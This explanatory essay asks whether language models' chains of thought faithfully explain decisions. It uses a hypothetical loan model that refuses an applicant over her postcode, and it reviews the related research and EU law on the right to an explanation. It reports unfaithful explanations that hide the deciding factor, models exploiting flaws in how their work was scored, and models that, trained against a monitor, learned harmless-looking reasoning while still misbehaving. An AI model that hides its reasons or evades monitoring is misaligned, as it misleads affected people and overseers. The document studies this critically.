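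An inaccurate explanation can also make a right answer look wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure, 13, without mentioning the change. Someone checking each line would find an error that the answer didn't depend on.

The applicant may want to contest the refusal, so she needs to know what it depended on and, ideally, what would have changed it. If she believes the explanation, she might wait until she has been in her job for two years and apply again. The model could then refuse her again because of her postcode, and she would have lost more than a year without challenging the factor that mattered. An absurd explanation would have harmed her less, because she would have objected at once.

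The bank's engineers want to know why the model rejects applicants it should approve. If they trust the explanation, they will look at how the model handles employment history. Barez and colleagues describe a similar mistake with a hypothetical self-driving car. The car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its chain of thought states that there are no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. Explanations can still give engineers ideas to test, and they sometimes reveal a fault directly. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which chains of thought revealed that models were exploiting flaws in how their work was scored.

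An auditor who wants to know whether the model is biased needs to look at many decisions. Suppose she tests 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. The model treats both applications alike in 910 pairs, refuses only the one from the poorer postcode in 80, and refuses only the one from the richer postcode in 10. The poorer postcode therefore lowers the approval rate by (80 − 10) / 1,000, or 7 percentage points. If the explanations for the 80 refusals from the poorer postcode all cite income and employment, reading them would not reveal the effect of postcode.

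Training the model not to mention postcodes could make the auditor's job harder. Baker and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Any mention of the postcode in an explanation is therefore worth investigating, but leaving it out isn't evidence that the postcode had no effect.

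### Whether a chain of thought is enough

Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Their case against sufficiency is stronger and rests largely on experiments like the hint tests and Claude's account of carrying the 1. They say less about necessity. People could in principle understand a model by examining its activations instead, but a loan applicant could do little with such methods. Barez and colleagues themselves say that the methods are resource-intensive, may not scale to larger models and can be hard even for experts to interpret.

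The paper sets three conditions for a faithful chain of thought: the reasoning must be sound, the answer must depend on it, and it must include everything relevant that influenced the answer. Requiring sound reasoning makes sense for the loan officer, who is checking the answer, but not for the applicant or the auditor. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, an explanation giving that reason would be accurate, and it is what she and the auditor need to read. It would still fail the first condition because the reasoning is bad. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that the explanation be accurate about the model.

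Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 preprints on chains of thought, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, to find out how often researchers treat the technique as a way to interpret models. GPT-4o classified each preprint based on its four most relevant passages. It classified 24.4% as presenting a model or dataset as interpretable because it used chains of thought, and another 3.4% as describing the technique that way without building on it. The share did not clearly decline over time.

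The claim was more common in some fields where errors can injure people. It appeared in 17 of 27 papers on autonomous vehicles (63%) and 16 of 42 on medicine (38%). One of the survey's four papers on law made the claim, but four papers are too few to support any conclusion about that field.

When the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83. They report that it wrongly found a claim in 5% of cases, so it may have missed claims more often than it wrongly found them. However, the researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt that chains of thought are not interpretable and that some papers "still" say they are, which could have made it more likely to find such claims. Some papers may also call a model interpretable only because people can follow its text, without claiming that the text shows how the model decided.

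Barez and colleagues propose that people keep using chains of thought to communicate but stop treating them as sufficient without further checks, and that researchers test faithfulness with the eventual decision in mind. They also want better methods for checking whether a chain influenced the answer. An experimenter could alter individual steps, as Lanham and colleagues did, swap the activations associated with each step, or train a second model to distinguish chains that influenced an answer from plausible ones that didn't.

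The paper describes limits of these methods. An altered step may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and a second model may fail on unfamiliar reasoning. A chain could pass all these checks and still leave out the loan applicant's postcode. The bank would have to edit her application rather than the chain to discover that omission.

Some researchers think an explanation can be valuable without being faithful. Barez and colleagues discuss an example in which a model reaches the correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use that justification to verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues object that such justifications may lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors. Both points can be true, because a doctor checking one diagnosis would need other evidence to find a pattern of errors.

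### Arguments for a person to weigh

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reasoned. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They think researchers should judge explanations partly by actionability, meaning how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. But they describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute, and write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

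These positions are compatible only if the paper separates claims about the case from claims about the model, which it doesn't do clearly. Suppose the model's explanation lists the older man's flat ST segment as a reason to suspect heart disease. The doctor can check his ECG and judge that reason using her own medical knowledge, so it doesn't matter whether the model used the finding. But she can't safely conclude that the model would have output "no" for a normal ST segment unless the explanation is faithful, because that is a claim about the model.

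Treating explanations as arguments therefore suits someone who is checking an answer. It helps the loan applicant much less, because she wants to know why the model refused her rather than how a bank might justify refusing. Herrewijnen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that self-explanations can help people audit, debug and contest decisions that models make themselves. They accept that explanations alone aren't enough for fully autonomous systems in high-stakes settings. They also consider the existing faithfulness tests unsuitable, so people have no agreed way to tell which explanations are safe to act on.

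Even a doctor who wants only arguments from the model depends on what it includes. If the younger man's age made the model more likely to answer "no", it might list his normal findings and leave out the flat ST segment. She could confirm every statement and still miss the omission, especially if she read the argument before the record.

A more promising suggestion in the same paper is to use a language model to put the results of other explanation methods into plain language. Readers then get text they can understand, and the organisation can check it against the original results. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the model may leave out results or invent causes, so they recommend constrained prompts, fixed output formats and a separate verification step.

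### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which appeared to contradict the decision. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the explanation did not match what the system had done, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned credit scoring and not a language model, but language models' explanations can have the same problem.

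The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are required by a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Under those two exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people subject to such automated decisions the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

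A bank may still have these duties even if a person confirms the model's refusals. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

In the 2025 case, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't meet this obligation by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It also can't refuse to explain by saying its system is too complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, because otherwise she couldn't contest the decision effectively.

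The phrase "actually applied" is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. To meet the legal standard, an explanation would have to be both accurate and understandable to the customer. The CJEU added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Researchers get this kind of information by editing a model's input and running the model again.

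The Austrian court also asked whether the customer must be able to check that the explanation is true, because companies could otherwise give false ones. The court's expert had recommended that the agency disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to her data, and a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU required an explanation of what the agency actually did, but did not specify how she could verify it herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

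### Article 86 of the AI Act

A separate right in the EU's AI Act, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes.

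It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But an amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main requirements for those systems, until 2 December 2027. The regulation does not amend Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) states that the dates for obligations the amendments don't address are unchanged.

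Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, although the rules that define its high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. An applicant refused a loan in October 2026 could argue that her bank's system already appears in Annex III, but the bank could reply that no system on that list is legally high-risk yet. Until a court or the EU settles the question, she would do better to rely on the GDPR.

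Waiting until December 2027 may not help her either. Under the amended Act, the rules generally apply to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Under the Council of the European Union text, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A private bank that introduced its model in 2026 and did not significantly change its design afterward might never have to provide an explanation under Article 86.

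The two heart patients could have a weaker claim to an explanation than the loan applicant. Medical devices usually count as high-risk under Annex I of the Act, and Article 86 doesn't cover Annex I systems. And if the doctor reaches her own conclusion after reading the model's answer, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing. A patient might then have no right under either provision to learn why the model gave the answer that influenced his doctor.

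### Whether a model could write the explanation

The model's own explanation would probably fail the CJEU's standard if the bank sent it to the applicant. It would be short, readable and specific to her, but it would omit the postcode. Nor could anyone tell from the text alone whether it describes the procedure "actually applied".

Sending her the full reasoning trace wouldn't solve the problem. If the bank used Claude or a model hosted by OpenAI, it would get at most a summary of the trace and would have to vouch for a trace it had never seen. With an open-weight model, the bank could disclose the whole trace, but the trace might not be concise enough and could still leave out the postcode.

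Published hint tests can't show how often a particular bank's model would fail to mention a postcode. Their results vary even for a single model. Besides the rates of 39% and 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, Barez and colleagues cite a third study, by Chua and Evans (2025), that found 59%.

The bank could instead measure what the decision depended on. Suppose it runs the application through the model 100 times as submitted, and 100 times with each of several changes. The numbers are invented.

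| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 96 |
| Two years in her job instead of eight months | 94 |
| Income 20% higher | 71 |
| Different postcode | 9 |

An accurate explanation would be that the postcode mattered most, that a higher income would have helped somewhat, and that more time in her job would have made no detectable difference. A language model could write this in plain words, and an employee could check it against the table. The explanation would then be based on measurements instead of the model's account of itself. The bank would also learn, before sending the letter, that it might be discriminating.

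The table covers only the changes the bank thought to try, so it could miss a factor nobody suspected, or two factors that matter only in combination. The bank would also have to use the same model and instructions that produced the refusal, because if it had updated either, the results would describe a different system.

Article 86 also requires the bank to explain the model's role in the decision, which the model can't work out from the application. Only the bank knows whether the officer read the application before she saw the model's answer, and how often officers overrule it. Suppose the model recommended a refusal because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation cited her income and short employment. The officer found the explanation convincing and refused the loan for those reasons. A letter giving them would be honest about the officer's decision, but the applicant wouldn't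 learn that the model had recommended a refusal because of her postcode, or that its explanation had persuaded the officer to agree.
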